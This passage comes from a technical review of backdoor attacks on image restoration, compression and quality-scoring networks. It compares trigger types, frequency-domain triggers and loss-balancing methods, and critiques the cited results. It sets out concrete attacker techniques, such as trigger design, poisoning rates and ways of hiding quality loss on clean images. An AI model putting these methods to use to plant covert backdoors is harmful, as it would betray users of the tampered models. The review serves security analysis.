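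In denoising, nearly every trigger produced the bug. With the patch, the SSIM between the output and the bug was between 0.973 and 1.000 across the five networks, and the lowest value for any trigger was 0.859, for the colour shift on MPRNet. The triggers differed mainly in what they did to clean images. This table gives the SSIM between the network's output for a clean input and the correct noise-free image:

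| Network | No backdoor | Optimised trigger | Gaussian noise | Colour | Filter | Patch | Blend | Reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPIR | 0.894 | 0.894 | 0.865 | 0.795 | 0.680 | 0.737 | 0.883 | 0.886 |
| SCUNet | 0.884 | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.751 | 0.672 | 0.767 | 0.876 | 0.837 |
| MPRNet | 0.908 | 0.915 | 0.724 | 0.743 | 0.739 | 0.745 | 0.885 | 0.883 |
| MIRNet | 0.917 | 0.906 | 0.699 | 0.836 | 0.833 | 0.858 | 0.894 | 0.900 |
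| ESRGAN | 0.911 | 0.909 | 0.591 | 0.789 | 0.772 | 0.499 | 0.868 | 0.881 |

The optimised trigger lowered the clean score by at most 0.011, while the patch lowered it by between 0.06 and 0.41. The largest drop was in an ESRGAN denoiser, whose clean score fell from 0.911 to 0.499, and that model would fail even a casual check by the user. Blends and reflections did much better than the patch, perhaps because the faint copy of the bug gave the network something to amplify.

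In super-resolution, several triggers failed to produce the bug at all. These are the SSIM values between the output for a triggered image and the bug, for four of the networks:

| Network | Optimised trigger | Gaussian noise | Patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPIR | 0.986 | 0.994 | 0.846 |
| SCUNet | 0.875 | 0.938 | 0.827 |
| MPRNet | 0.988 | 0.978 | 0.499 |
| ESRGAN | 0.997 | 0.991 | 0.269 |

The optimised trigger came closer to the bug than the patch did on all four models, but the noise came closer still on DPIR and SCUNet. On SCUNet, the colour shift, filter, blend and reflection also came closer than the optimised trigger, which ranked sixth of the seven triggers.

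The optimised trigger's advantage over noise is again mostly in quality on clean images. For SCUNet super-resolution, the score on clean images was 0.849 without a backdoor, 0.836 with the optimised trigger and 0.752 with noise. For MPRNet, the scores were 0.874, 0.872 and 0.809. On ESRGAN even this advantage seems small. With two of the other loss weightings, the network with the noise trigger scored 0.872 and 0.866 on clean images, slightly above the 0.865 of the network without a backdoor.

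The noise also changed the input more. Its standard deviation was 20 levels, so almost half of the values changed by more than 15, the limit for the optimised trigger. The optimised trigger therefore achieved similar results with a smaller change to the input, which helps an attacker hide it. Testing random noise within the same 15-level limit would show how much the optimisation contributes, but the comparison doesn't include this.

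### Why the patch failed on ESRGAN

The gap between 0.997 and 0.269 on ESRGAN is by far the largest in the table. The receptive field, the part of the input that can influence a given output pixel, may explain this. Each 3 by 3 convolutional layer passes information one pixel further in each direction. In a 128 by 128 input, the opposite corner is 112 pixels from the edge of the patch, so a network made only of such layers would need 112 of them before the patch could affect that corner. Noise and the optimised trigger cover the whole image, so every region contains part of the trigger.

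The denoising results count against this explanation. ESRGAN with the same kind of patch reached 0.973, and MPRNet reached 0.988, compared with only 0.499 in super-resolution. Both designs could evidently carry the signal from the corner to the rest of the picture. The comparison is imperfect because a super-resolution network also has to enlarge the image and may differ in other details. But if its inputs were smaller than 128 by 128, the signal would have had less distance to cover.

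Triggers that cover the whole image failed in super-resolution too, so distance can't explain these failures. On MPRNet, the colour shift reached only 0.390 and the filter 0.231, both below the patch. With one of the other loss weightings on ESRGAN, the reflection reached 0.359, the same as the patch.

The MIRNet results partly support the receptive-field explanation. MIRNet processes the image at several scales at once, which shortens the path between distant regions, and its patch scored between 0.995 and 0.996 in super-resolution with three of the loss weightings. A limited receptive field may therefore make a patch harder to learn on some networks, but it doesn't explain the whole pattern.

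A better explanation may be that each network learned mainly one of the two tasks. With one weighting, the ESRGAN super-resolution network with a patch trigger scored 0.864 on clean images, practically the same as the network without a backdoor, but only 0.160 on similarity to the bug. It had learned to restore photographs and mostly ignored the trigger. The ESRGAN denoiser did the opposite, scoring 0.973 on the bug and 0.499 on clean images. Jiang and colleagues warn that the task with the larger loss can dominate the combined loss and leave training stuck at a poor solution.

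The kind of trigger probably also matters. The LR images in super-resolution are shrunken photographs with little grain, so a noise-like pattern stands out everywhere, while a colour shift or a filter can look like a change in lighting. In denoising, the ordinary inputs are already noisy, so the network has to distinguish one noise pattern from all the others. This explanation would fit the heavy losses in clean quality that the Gaussian trigger caused on MPRNet, MIRNet and ESRGAN, but it doesn't fit SCUNet, where the colour shift reached 0.993 in super-resolution.

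If smooth triggers are harder for super-resolution networks to learn, an attacker must trade off hiding the trigger against making it work. *BadRefSR* (2025), which describes the attack on reference-based super-resolution, also uses six triggers from classification, including photo filters selected because they leave no high-frequency artefacts, such as fine grain. But in Jiang and colleagues' tests, the colour shift and the filter were the two weakest triggers for super-resolution on both DPIR and MPRNet.

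Two further experiments would separate these explanations. The first would repeat the patch at regular intervals, so that every part of the image is near a patch, without making the trigger more like noise. The second would measure how the error changes with distance from a single patch. If the patch's reach is limited, the bug should appear near it and an ordinary photograph further away, whereas a network that doesn't respond to the trigger should return an ordinary photograph everywhere. A single SSIM value for the whole image can't distinguish these two cases.

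### The combined score and the small test sets

Jiang and colleagues rank the triggers by adding the SSIM on clean images to the SSIM between triggered outputs and the bug. They report that the optimised trigger always has the highest total on every network. For the networks with full results above, this is true when each trigger uses its best loss weighting, but not under every weighting when all triggers use the same one. For example, for super-resolution on MIRNet with fixed weights, the patch scored 1.865 and the optimised trigger 1.851.

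Adding the two values treats them as interchangeable, and for an attacker they aren't. Losing 0.1 on clean images may lead the user to reject the model, while a bug picture with an SSIM of 0.89 instead of 0.99 may still do its job. Consider super-resolution on SCUNet, where the network without a backdoor scored 0.849 on clean images:

| Trigger | Clean images | Similarity to the bug | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
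| Colour shift | 0.720 | 0.993 | 1.713 |
| Optimised | 0.836 | 0.875 | 1.711 |

The total underrates the paper's own trigger, placing it slightly below the colour shift, which reduces quality on clean images almost ten times as much. It also ranks the ruined ESRGAN denoiser, at 1.472, well above the ESRGAN super-resolution network that did not respond to its patch, at 1.024, although both attacks failed. Setting a maximum acceptable quality loss on clean images and comparing only the triggers that stay within it would be more informative.

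The test sets are too small to distinguish close scores reliably. On 14 images, the difference between 0.997 for the optimised trigger and 0.991 for noise on ESRGAN could come from a single image that scored 0.91 with noise while the other 13 scored 0.997. On the 8 denoising images, MPRNet scored 0.915 on clean inputs with the optimised trigger's backdoor and 0.908 without a backdoor. Planting a backdoor is unlikely to improve a denoiser, so differences of this size probably reflect chance in training or in the choice of images. The tables give one value for each setting and don't show the spread over repeated training runs.

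The large gaps are more reliable. A single image could not lower an average over 14 images from 0.997 to 0.269, and the patch also failed on ESRGAN with other loss weightings. Jiang and colleagues' data therefore support the claims that the choice of trigger matters a great deal and that a patch that works in denoising can fail in super-resolution. The data don't establish that the optimised trigger is better than noise at producing the target.

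### Whether a clean network already reacts

Jiang and colleagues optimise the trigger to push a network's outputs towards the bug before any backdoor training, so part of the final result could in principle come from an ordinary weakness of the network. Adding the trigger to the clean network's inputs and measuring how similar its outputs are to the bug would test this directly, but the published comparison does not include this score.

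Some effect is likely, because reducing L_t would otherwise be pointless, but its size is harder to guess. A network that passed the pattern through unchanged would alter each output value by at most 15 levels, far too little to turn a photograph into a different picture. Dai and Jiang's attack on reference-based super-resolution showed that networks can amplify small changes. But they searched for a pattern that would do damage, which is much easier than making a network output a chosen picture.

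The noise trigger indirectly checks whether the backdoor relies on a weakness in the clean network. Nobody chose the noise to produce the bug, so there is no particular reason to expect a clean network to turn it into one. After backdoor training, ESRGAN still reached 0.991 with it. Training can therefore produce almost the entire effect by itself, and the 0.997 for the optimised trigger doesn't depend on such a weakness.

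The missing measurement still matters for the claim that optimisation gives training a useful start. If the clean network's output moves only slightly towards the bug, the benefit may have another cause, such as the optimised pattern being easier to detect than random noise. The measurement also matters for identifying a backdoored model by comparing it with a clean one. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that universal perturbations made for one classifier often work on others. If the same is true of image-to-image networks, a clean model might also react to the trigger, so a reaction alone would not prove that someone had planted a backdoor.

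## Frequency-domain triggers fitted to the image or scaled to the output

In Jiang and colleagues' super-resolution tests, triggers that spread fine grain over the whole image generally produced the attacker's target output more reliably than a corner patch did. A frequency-domain trigger also spreads a change over the image, but gives the attacker more control over it. The attacker describes the image as a sum of waves, strengthens or weakens some of them, and converts the result back into pixels.

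### Images as sums of waves

The discrete cosine transform (DCT) performs this conversion on a row or block of pixels. Take a row of four pixels with the values 90, 100, 110 and 120. The transform compares the row with four fixed wave patterns. For each pattern, it multiplies the pixels by the matching pattern values and adds up the products to get a coefficient:

| Wave pattern | Coefficient for this row |
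|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 210.0 |
| 0.65, 0.27, −0.27, −0.65 | −22.3 |
| 0.50, −0.50, −0.50, 0.50 | 0.0 |
| 0.27, −0.65, 0.65, −0.27 | −1.6 |

The first coefficient measures overall brightness, the second measures the gradual ramp from dark to light, and the last two measure faster alternations, which this row hardly contains. Multiplying each pattern by its coefficient and adding the results reproduces the original row.

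Suppose an attacker adds 8 to the third coefficient. The pixels change by 4, −4, −4 and 4, giving 94, 96, 106 and 124, and the average brightness stays the same. The squared pixel changes add up to 64, or 8 squared. With patterns scaled this way, the sum of the squared pixel changes always equals the sum of the squared coefficient changes, so the attacker can limit the pixel error by limiting the changes to the coefficients.

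A square block works the same way in two directions, so a block of 16 by 16 pixels has 256 coefficients per colour channel, from low frequencies (broad areas of light and dark) to high ones (changes from one pixel to the next). The related Fourier transform describes each wave by its amplitude, or strength, and its phase, or position. *FreqDoor* (2026), an attack on models that handle images and text together, copies some amplitudes from a trigger picture into a clean one but keeps the clean picture's phase, which preserves the scene.

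### What happens to a trigger when the image changes

Many image regression models process only part of an image at a time. In *Backdoor Attacks against No-Reference Image Quality Assessment Models via a Scalable Trigger*, Yu, Xia and colleagues (2024) attacked networks that rate a photograph by scoring random crops and averaging the results. In one of their datasets, the networks score 25 crops of 224 by 224 pixels from each 500 by 500 pixel image.

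A 16 by 16 patch in the corner of such an image would rarely matter. A crop can start at 277 positions in each direction, and only 16 of them let it overlap the patch. Each crop therefore has a (16/277)², or about 0.3%, chance of including any of the patch, and for roughly 92% of images none of the 25 crops would include it.

If the attacker instead makes the same change to the DCT coefficients of every 16 by 16 block, the pattern repeats every 16 pixels. Any crop then contains the equivalent of 196 copies. A crop that begins in the middle of a block contains the same repeating pattern, but shifted. When a large picture is blended over the whole image, each crop contains a different part of the picture. Yu and colleagues suggest that this is why blending largely failed in their tests.

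Repeating the trigger doesn't protect it against changes that affect every copy. Shrinking a photograph by a factor of 4 removes waves shorter than about 8 pixels, including most of the middle frequencies in a 16-pixel block. An attacker targeting a super-resolution network would therefore have to add such a trigger to the low-resolution image after shrinking.

Lossy compression is a more common problem. JPEG computes the DCT of small blocks and rounds the coefficients, most coarsely at high frequencies. If it rounded the third coefficient in the example to the nearest multiple of 20, the attacker's 8 would become 0 and the trigger would disappear. Li, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression*, found this effect in classifier attacks. Compressing the poisoned training images more strongly lowered success rates, as did removing high frequencies from triggered test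 images. Their remedy requires the attacker to also control how the poisoned files are compressed, in order to allocate more bits to the regions that carry the trigger.

Yu and colleagues use the middle 64 of the 256 frequencies as a compromise, arguing that low-frequency changes disturb the picture too much and high-frequency changes are less robust.

### Larger files or ruined pictures

Learned image compression replaces a hand-designed format such as JPEG with neural networks. An encoder turns the picture into a set of numbers, an entropy module rounds them and packs them into bits, and a decoder rebuilds the picture. Training minimises

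R(x) + λ · D(x),

where R is the number of bits, D is the squared error of the rebuilt picture, and λ sets how much accuracy matters relative to file size.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Image Compression via Adaptive Frequency Trigger*, planted backdoors in two compression models. Their paper came out a year before *I2I Backdoor*, so Jiang and colleagues' claim to the first attack on image-to-image networks holds only if compression models don't count as image-to-image networks.

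Poisoning the training data would be awkward here because the picture is both the input and the target output, so there is no separate label to replace. The attacker instead starts from a trained model and retrains only the encoder on public photographs, leaving the decoder unchanged. The attacker then offers the result for download.

A small network makes the trigger. It divides the picture into blocks, computes their DCT, and adds a general pattern in the middle frequencies, multiplied by a weight that varies from block to block. The weights depend on the picture, so each picture gets its own trigger. The triggered picture typically differs from the clean one by about 1.3 levels out of 255 per pixel, a PSNR of 46 dB. The attacker trains this network and the encoder together.

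One objective makes the file larger without harming the picture. With x_p as the triggered version of x, the loss is

R(x) + λ · max( D(x), D(x_p) ) − β · R(x_p).

Because of the minus sign, the loss falls as the triggered picture's file gets longer, and β sets the strength of this effect. The maximum makes training focus on whichever of the two rebuilt pictures has the larger error. Yu and colleagues found an earlier version, which weighted the two errors separately, hard to balance because one term could overwhelm the other.

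A second objective ruins the picture and keeps the file small:

max( R(x), R(x_p) ) + λ · D(x) + βλ · PSNR( x, f(x_p) ),

where f(x_p) is the picture rebuilt from the triggered input. Here training lowers the PSNR of the triggered result as far as it can.

Yu and colleagues put both backdoors into a single model, along with two others aimed at downstream models. These are the results on the 24 photographs of the Kodak test set:

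| Encoder and input | PSNR (dB) | Bits per pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Untampered, clean photograph | 31.08 | 0.275 |
| Backdoored, clean photograph | 30.85 | 0.260 |
| Backdoored, file-size trigger | 31.09 | 9.053 |
| Backdoored, picture-quality trigger | 5.02 | 0.224 |

For a Kodak photograph of 768 by 512 pixels, the file grows from about 13 to 445 kilobytes, and the rebuilt picture is as good as before. Someone looking only at the pictures would not notice the attack, but it could fill a server's storage or slow a connection.

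At a PSNR of 5.02 dB, the triggered output is further from the original than a plain mid-grey rectangle would be. No pixel differs from mid-grey by more than about 128 levels, so the rectangle scores at least 6 dB against any photograph.

On clean photographs, PSNR fell by only 0.23 dB. The files also became about 5% smaller, so part of the loss may reflect a different balance between file size and accuracy.

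In a journal extension, *Robust and Transferable Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Image Compression*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) attacked three more models. On one of them, STF, the file-size trigger produced an average of 43.95 bits per pixel, almost twice the 24 needed for an uncompressed colour image. They also tried retraining the decoder instead of the encoder. Retraining the decoder cannot change the file size, because the encoder has already written the file. It also damaged pictures less, with a PSNR of 8.53 dB compared with 6.18 dB when they retrained the encoder. They suspect that the untouched encoder weakens the trigger before it reaches the decoder.

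The extension also shows that mild JPEG compression can mostly defeat such a faint trigger. On the AE-Hyperprior model, the picture-quality trigger lowered the PSNR to 5.64 dB, but when the triggered picture was first saved as a JPEG at quality 90, the PSNR was 29.64 dB. A visible white patch was a weaker trigger, with a PSNR of 19.67 dB, but JPEG barely affected it. In response, Yu and colleagues chose frequencies that change less under blur, noise and JPEG, and trained the encoder on triggered pictures processed in these ways.

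### A different trigger for each face

Face restoration networks turn blurred, noisy or damaged portraits into sharp ones. Song, Gao and colleagues (2024) argue in *AS-FIBA* that a fixed target image makes little sense for attacking these networks, because a user who received an unrelated picture would immediately notice something was wrong. Their backdoored model instead returns a blurry face, which looks like an ordinary failure.

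The attacker creates the target by shrinking the degraded input to a tenth of its size and enlarging it again, so a portrait 500 pixels wide keeps only as much detail as one 50 pixels wide. This relative target is easy to compute because it depends only on the input, not on the correct restored face.

A second network makes the trigger from the portrait and a trigger picture. It splits the features of both into low and high frequencies and adds a weighted share of the trigger picture's features to the portrait's. The weights come from the portrait, so the same trigger picture changes each portrait differently.

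The attacker trains this network like a system for hiding messages in images. The altered portrait must look like the original, while a helper network must be able to recover the trigger picture from the difference between the two. This stage doesn't involve a restoration model, so the attacker can use the same trigger generator against any of them. The compression attack instead trains its trigger generator and encoder together.

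To plant the backdoor, the attacker trains the restoration model F on three kinds of input:

λ₁ · ‖F(I) − I_gt‖ + λ₂ · ‖F(I_p) − I_0.1‖ + (1 − λ₁ − λ₂) · ‖F(I′_p) − I_gt‖.

Here I is a degraded face, I_gt the sharp original, I_p the face with the trigger, and I_0.1 the blurry target. In the last term, I′_p is a face altered with a different trigger picture, and the model must restore this face normally. Without this term, the model might respond to any hidden picture. Nguyen and Tran used random warps for the same purpose.

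Song and colleagues count an attack as successful when the output is closer, as measured by LPIPS, to the blurry target than to an untampered model's restoration of the same face. The clean score is the share of trigger-free faces whose output is closer to the untampered model's restoration. The following figures are averages over three sets of real photographs. ISSBA and FIBA are earlier attacks from other tasks. ISSBA also makes a separate trigger for each image, while FIBA mixes in a trigger picture's frequencies using a hand-designed rule.

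| Restoration model | AS-FIBA, ASR | AS-FIBA, clean score | ISSBA, ASR | FIBA, ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiFaceGAN | 89.4% | 98.3% | 97.6% | 83.1% |
| GFP-GAN | 99.9% | 100.0% | 99.1% | 99.7% |
| VQFR | 95.8% | 100.0% | 95.7% | 96.0% |
| GPEN | 24.2% | 94.6% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| CodeFormer | 82.7% | 81.5% | 96.9% | 88.4% |
| RestoreFormer | 98.3% | 99.9% | 98.8% | 100.0% |
| Average | 81.7% | 95.7% | 81.8% | 77.9% |

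AS-FIBA's lead over FIBA comes entirely from GPEN. Over the other five models, AS-FIBA averages 93.2%, FIBA 93.4% and ISSBA 97.6%. Even on GPEN, AS-FIBA succeeds mostly on one set of photographs, where it reached 56%, compared with 16% and 0.1% on the other two sets.

It is unclear why GPEN resists AS-FIBA. Its pretrained face generator might make blurry output hard to learn, but GFP-GAN also builds on one, and AS-FIBA succeeded against it almost every time.

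The success test is easy to pass. An output at a distance of 0.30 from the blurry target and 0.31 from the good restoration counts as a success, although it may resemble neither. A high clean score is equally easy to get, because a mediocre restoration can still be closer to a good one than to a heavily blurred one. CodeFormer's 81.5% is therefore a serious failure, with nearly one clean face in five coming out closer to the blurry version. The paper also gives no result for an untampered model on triggered faces, which would show how much of the blurring the trigger causes by itself.

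Song and colleagues describe their trigger as less perceptible than those of WaNet, ISSBA and FIBA, but their measurements don't fully support this. Before any attack, the degraded faces scored 22.21 dB against the sharp originals. AS-FIBA's trigger lowered this to 21.99 dB and FIBA's to 21.09 dB, while ISSBA's left it almost unchanged at 22.19 dB. The three triggers rank in the same order by SSIM. AS-FIBA's trigger changed the LPIPS score least, although ISSBA's changed it toward better quality.

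AS-FIBA mostly changes the low frequencies, where the mean squared difference from the clean face was 35.5, compared with 0.59 in the high frequencies. FIBA's low-frequency difference was much larger, at 312.2. A low-frequency trigger should survive JPEG better than the faint middle-frequency one in the compression attack, but Song and colleagues didn't test this.

### Moving a quality score by a chosen amount

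A no-reference image quality model predicts how people would rate a photograph, here on a scale from 0 to 100, without a perfect version to compare it with. Developers use such scores to evaluate image transmission, video compression and restoration methods.

Yu, Xia and colleagues wanted a backdoor with a dial. The attacker picks a number α between −1 and 1, multiplies the trigger t by it, and adds the result to the DCT coefficients of every block. The intended output is

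f( T(x, α·t) ) = y + 40·α,

where T adds the scaled trigger and y is the photograph's normal score. For a photograph rated 55, α = 0.5 should give 75 and α = −0.75 should give 25. The attacker chooses α after the victim has trained the model, and can choose a new value for each photograph.

The attacker in this case can only supply data, and uses a substitute model to find a trigger. The trigger is a universal perturbation of the DCT coefficients that changes the scores as much as possible within a limit on pixel error. The search counts changes in either direction, so the model has to learn from the poisoned pairs that a positive α means a higher score. To make these pairs, the attacker adds the trigger to 20% of the training images at various strengths and moves each label by 40·α.

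The main tests used strengths of ±0.1, ±0.2 and so on up to ±1. The average intended shift was therefore 22 points, which is also the average error of a model that ignores the trigger. WaNet's warp, which Yu and colleagues tried for comparison, scored between 21.96 and 22.08 and so had practically no effect. Their own trigger did much better:

| Dataset and model | Clean error, before → after | Average share of intended shift | Average error of the shift |
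|---|---|---|---|
| LIVEC, HyperIQA | 9.47 → 9.52 | 0.63 | 8.7 points |
| LIVEC, DBCNN | 10.48 → 9.98 | 0.56 | 9.5 points |
| LIVEC, TReS | 15.22 → 17.31 | 0.73 | 10.2 points |
| KonIQ-10k, HyperIQA | 7.00 → 6.93 | 0.65 | 6.4 points |
| KonIQ-10k, DBCNN | 6.74 → 7.03 | 0.69 | 5.2 points |
| KonIQ-10k, TReS | 19.20 → 22.24 | 0.93 | 9.0 points |

The clean error is the root mean squared difference from human ratings. It hardly changed for HyperIQA and DBCNN but rose by 2 to 3 points for TReS.

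Scaling the trigger controls the size of the shift, but imprecisely. For five of the six models, the average shift was between 56% and 73% of the intended one. The figure for TReS on KonIQ-10k was 93%, but its average error was much larger than DBCNN's, so shifts that were too large probably offset others that were too small. Sun and colleagues' average crowd-count ratio can hide errors in the same way.

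The range also depends on the photograph. One rated 80 is only 20 points below the top of the scale, so its rating cannot rise by the full 40.

Yu and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect a roughly linear response. For small α, the output of a smooth function is approximately

f(x) + α · s,

where s is the slope of the output with respect to α at zero. The argument is correct, but it says nothing about the size of s. The dial is accurate only if s is close to 40 and stays there as α grows.

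The measured response isn't linear in this sense. A linear response would produce the same share of the intended shift at every strength, but Yu and colleagues report large shifts when α is beyond ±0.5 and less precise control within that range, where the model has more trouble recognising the trigger. A hypothetical model that delivered 90% of every shift above 20 points and 30% of every smaller one would average 60%, close to several values in the table.

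This behaviour lies somewhere between a shift and a switch. The toy calculation in the previous section showed that adding a constant to every score is the one relative target that needs no switch, but training still seems to have produced a model that partly ignores weak triggers. Yu and colleagues consider this tolerable because attackers usually want large changes. It would matter to an attacker who wanted to move a product just past a competitor without attracting attention, though one who could query the model could correct for it by trying different trigger strengths.

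The strengths used in the poisoned data affect the precision. Using only ±1 made the shifts larger. On KonIQ-10k, this raised HyperIQA's shift from 65% to 85% of the intended amount, but the average error also rose from 6.4 to 7.5 points. With TReS, the average shift was 109% of the intended amount. Lowering the poisoning rate from 20% to 5% reduced HyperIQA's shift to 28% of the intended amount on LIVEC and 40% on KonIQ-10k. A variant that leaves the labels unchanged produced between 29% and 60% of the intended shift at the full rate.

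At full strength, the trigger changes the image much more than the one in the compression attack. The PSNR between the clean and the triggered photograph was 30.1 dB on LIVEC and 36.3 dB on KonIQ-10k, which means typical pixel changes of about 8 and 4 levels. Changes that large can make a photograph look worse, so some of the drop in score at negative α could reflect a real loss of quality. An untampered model's scores on the same photographs would show whether it does, but the published results don't include them.

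### What attackers gain over a fixed trigger and a fixed target

The compression experiments give the best evidence on whether a trigger has to fit the image. In the journal extension, Yu, Wang and colleagues trained encoders with five kinds of trigger and the same losses. FTrojan adds a fixed pattern to the DCT coefficients, here in 100 frequencies instead of its usual two. LIRA, like the adaptive trigger, makes a new pattern for each image with a trained network, but it works directly on pixels. The figures are averages over each model's quality levels:

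| Trigger | Bits per pixel, AE-Hyperprior | Bits per pixel, Cheng-Anchor | PSNR, AE-Hyperprior | PSNR, Cheng-Anchor | PSNR, STF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive frequency trigger | 6.21 | 11.18 | 5.64 | 6.18 | 5.94 |
| FTrojan | 5.60 | 10.64 | 14.90 | 21.55 | 10.68 |
| LIRA | 5.91 | 10.56 | 10.74 | 13.62 | 32.04 |
| White patch | 1.19 | 1.56 | 19.67 | 14.99 | 14.40 |
| Blend | 0.74 | 2.89 | 33.01 | 29.84 | 32.19 |

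A fixed frequency pattern inflates the file almost as much as an adaptive one. In the 2023 paper, removing the weights that vary from block to block likewise lowered the bitrate only from 9.45 to 9.08 bits per pixel. The adaptive trigger is clearly better at ruining the picture on all three models. But the attacker also optimised it during training, while FTrojan's pattern stayed fixed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fitting the trigger to each image. LIRA's failure on STF shows that a separate trigger for each image isn't enough by itself.

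The patch results are relevant to an experiment proposed in the previous section. Yu and colleagues repeated the patch every 256 pixels, so a Kodak photograph contained six patches. These six plainly visible patches did less damage than a frequency pattern that changes pixels by about one level. The comparison doesn't include a patch used only once, so the effect of repetition remains unknown.

The quality-score attack uses one optimised pattern for all images and varies only its strength. When the attacker also changed the labels, FTrojan again came close to the optimised pattern. On KonIQ-10k with DBCNN, FTrojan's average error was 5.6 points, compared with 5.2 for the optimised pattern, and the largest gap between them with changed labels was about 1.5 points. Blending random noise over the whole image left errors of 14 to 20 points. Most of the benefit in this setting therefore seems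 to come from repeating a frequency pattern in every block, and only a little from searching for a universal perturbation. The search mattered much more when the labels were unchanged. The optimised pattern's average error was then 7 to 10 points lower than FTrojan's in three of four comparisons, and about 1 point lower in the fourth.

Triggers that differ from image to image may also evade several defences that look for one pattern shared by all triggered inputs. However, the attacker has to run a trained network on every image to produce them, whereas a scaled pattern needs only a multiplication and an addition per coefficient.

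A frequency trigger can also lose its main strength if the attacker confines it to a small area, because a random crop could miss that area as easily as it could miss a patch. For example, *SFIBA* (2025), an attack on classifiers, restricts its frequency changes to a single block of the image.

An attack without a fixed target is easier to learn, since none of these models has to draw an unrelated picture. It is also harder to notice. A user might blame a blurred face on a bad photograph, an oversized file on an inefficient format, or a strange score on the model's ordinary errors.

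As with other attacks that only degrade the output, a very large file or a PSNR of 5 dB is weak evidence of control. The quality-score attack is measured by how far the output is from a target score chosen in advance, so its average error of 5 to 10 points is more informative than the face attack's higher success rates.

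## Keeping the output on clean images unchanged

A backdoor that blurs faces or shifts quality scores is useful to an attacker only while people keep using the model, and they will stop if it handles ordinary images badly. Planting a backdoor changes a network's weights, which also alters its activations on clean images. These changes don't affect a classifier's label unless they change which class scores highest, but they do appear in the pixels that a restoration model outputs.

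Let e be a clean restoration model's error at some pixel and d the change that the backdoor makes there. The new mean squared error is

mean(e²) + 2 · mean(e·d) + mean(d²).

Ordinary training has already removed most errors that a small change in the weights could correct, so the middle term should be close to zero when d is small. The last term can only add to the error. For example, the untampered ESRGAN network that Guo and colleagues trained had a PSNR of 26.56 dB on Set14, which is a mean squared error of about 144. A backdoor that changed a typical pixel by 2 levels would raise that error by 4 and lower the PSNR by about 0.12 dB.

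### One loss for two tasks

Jiang and colleagues start from the sum of two errors, L_c for clean images and L_b for triggered ones. An attacker who trains the model can also give them different weights:

L(θ) = w_c · L_c(θ) + w_b · L_b(θ).

An attacker who only supplies data can't choose these weights. The victim's training averages the error over all pairs, which at a poisoning rate p amounts to

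(1 − p) · L_c + p · L_b.

A poisoning rate of 10% therefore gives weights of 0.9 and 0.1. Guo and colleagues include adjustable weights in their formula for BadSR, but the attacker they describe could change them only by changing the number of poisoned pairs. On LIIF, one of their five networks, raising the rate from 5% to 30% increased the attack success rate from 68.4% to 91.9% and lowered the clean SSIM from 0.819 to 0.764. Going from 20% to 30% added only 0.9 points to the success rate but lowered the clean SSIM by 0.035.

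### When the two tasks pull in opposite directions

The gradient of a loss is the direction of weight change that increases the loss fastest, so training moves the weights the opposite way. The clean task has gradient g_c and the backdoor task has gradient g_b. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar et al., 2020) defines two gradients as conflicting when the angle between them is greater than 90 degrees, which makes their dot product negative.

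For example, in a network with two weights, the clean-loss gradient g_c = (2, 0) and the backdoor-loss gradient g_b = (−3, 4) conflict because their dot product is negative (−6). Their sum is (−1, 4). A step against this sum with step size 0.01 lowers the backdoor loss by about 0.19 but raises the clean loss by about 0.02.

Gradient projection, or PCGrad, removes the conflicting part. Jiang and colleagues apply it to the backdoor gradient:

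g_b′ = g_b − ( g_b·g_c / ‖g_c‖² ) · g_c.

In the example, this is (−3, 4) + 1.5 · (2, 0) = (0, 4), which is at right angles to g_c. The combined direction becomes (2, 4), and both losses now fall. The original method also projects the clean gradient in the same way, which turns (2, 0) into (1.28, 0.96). These are the approximate effects of one step:

| Update | Change in clean loss | Change in backdoor loss |
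|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | +0.020 | −0.190 |
| Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 | −0.030 | +0.029 |
| Projecting the backdoor gradient only | −0.040 | −0.100 |
| Projecting both gradients | −0.026 | −0.160 |

In this example, fixed loss weights only determine which task gets worse. Projecting only the backdoor gradient prioritises clean quality, because the clean loss falls as much as it would without a backdoor. This holds only for small steps in exactly this direction. Jiang and colleagues trained with Adam, which rescales the update for each model parameter, so an actual step could still increase the clean loss.

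Yu and colleagues point out that following the sum of two conflicting gradients in small steps still reduces the total loss, so conflict isn't harmful by itself. They expect it to do harm when one gradient is also much larger than the other and the loss curves sharply, because a step then helps the dominant task less, and hurts the other task more, than a linear estimate from the gradients would suggest. With a fixed-target backdoor, one gradient seems likely to be much larger early in training, when the network still outputs photographs that are far from the target picture.

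Later work on ordinary multi-task learning found limits to projection. *Recon* (2023) reports that such methods reduce the number of conflicts only slightly, and sometimes increase it. According to *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021), projection could settle on any compromise where neither task can improve without harming the other. An attacker using projection therefore can't choose how much clean quality to give up. In *Gradient Deconfliction via Orthogonal Projections onto Subspaces For Multi-task Learning* (2025), Zhu, Wang and colleagues propose a version that removes all conflicts and lets the developer set a preference between the tasks.

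### Weights that adjust during training

Jiang and colleagues compared projection against fixed weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and against two methods that adjust the weights automatically. The first is uncertainty weighting, which Kendall, Gal and Cipolla proposed in *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics* (2017) after finding that results depended heavily on hand-set weights and that each trial of new weights could take days.

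Their method treats each correct answer as the network's output plus random noise of variance σ². The likelihood of the training data under this assumption leads to the loss

L_c / (2σ_c²) + L_b / (2σ_b²) + log(σ_c · σ_b),

and training adjusts σ_c and σ_b together with the network. A task with a larger σ gets less weight. Without the logarithm, training could reduce the loss simply by making both values of σ enormous.

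For a given squared error L, the best σ² is L itself, so each task's weight is inversely proportional to its current error. If the clean error L_c is 100 and the backdoor error L_b is 400, the clean task gets four times the weight. This protects clean images early on, but the balance can reverse. L_b can fall much further than L_c, because a network can learn to reproduce one fixed picture almost perfectly but can never recover every detail of an unseen photograph. Once L_b has fallen to 1 with L_c still at 100, the backdoor task gets a hundred times the weight of the clean task.

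The other method, dynamic weight averaging, comes from Liu, Johns and Davison (2018), in *End-to-End Multi-Task Learning with Attention*. It gives more weight to the task that is improving more slowly. For each task i it computes r_i, the latest loss divided by the one before, and sets

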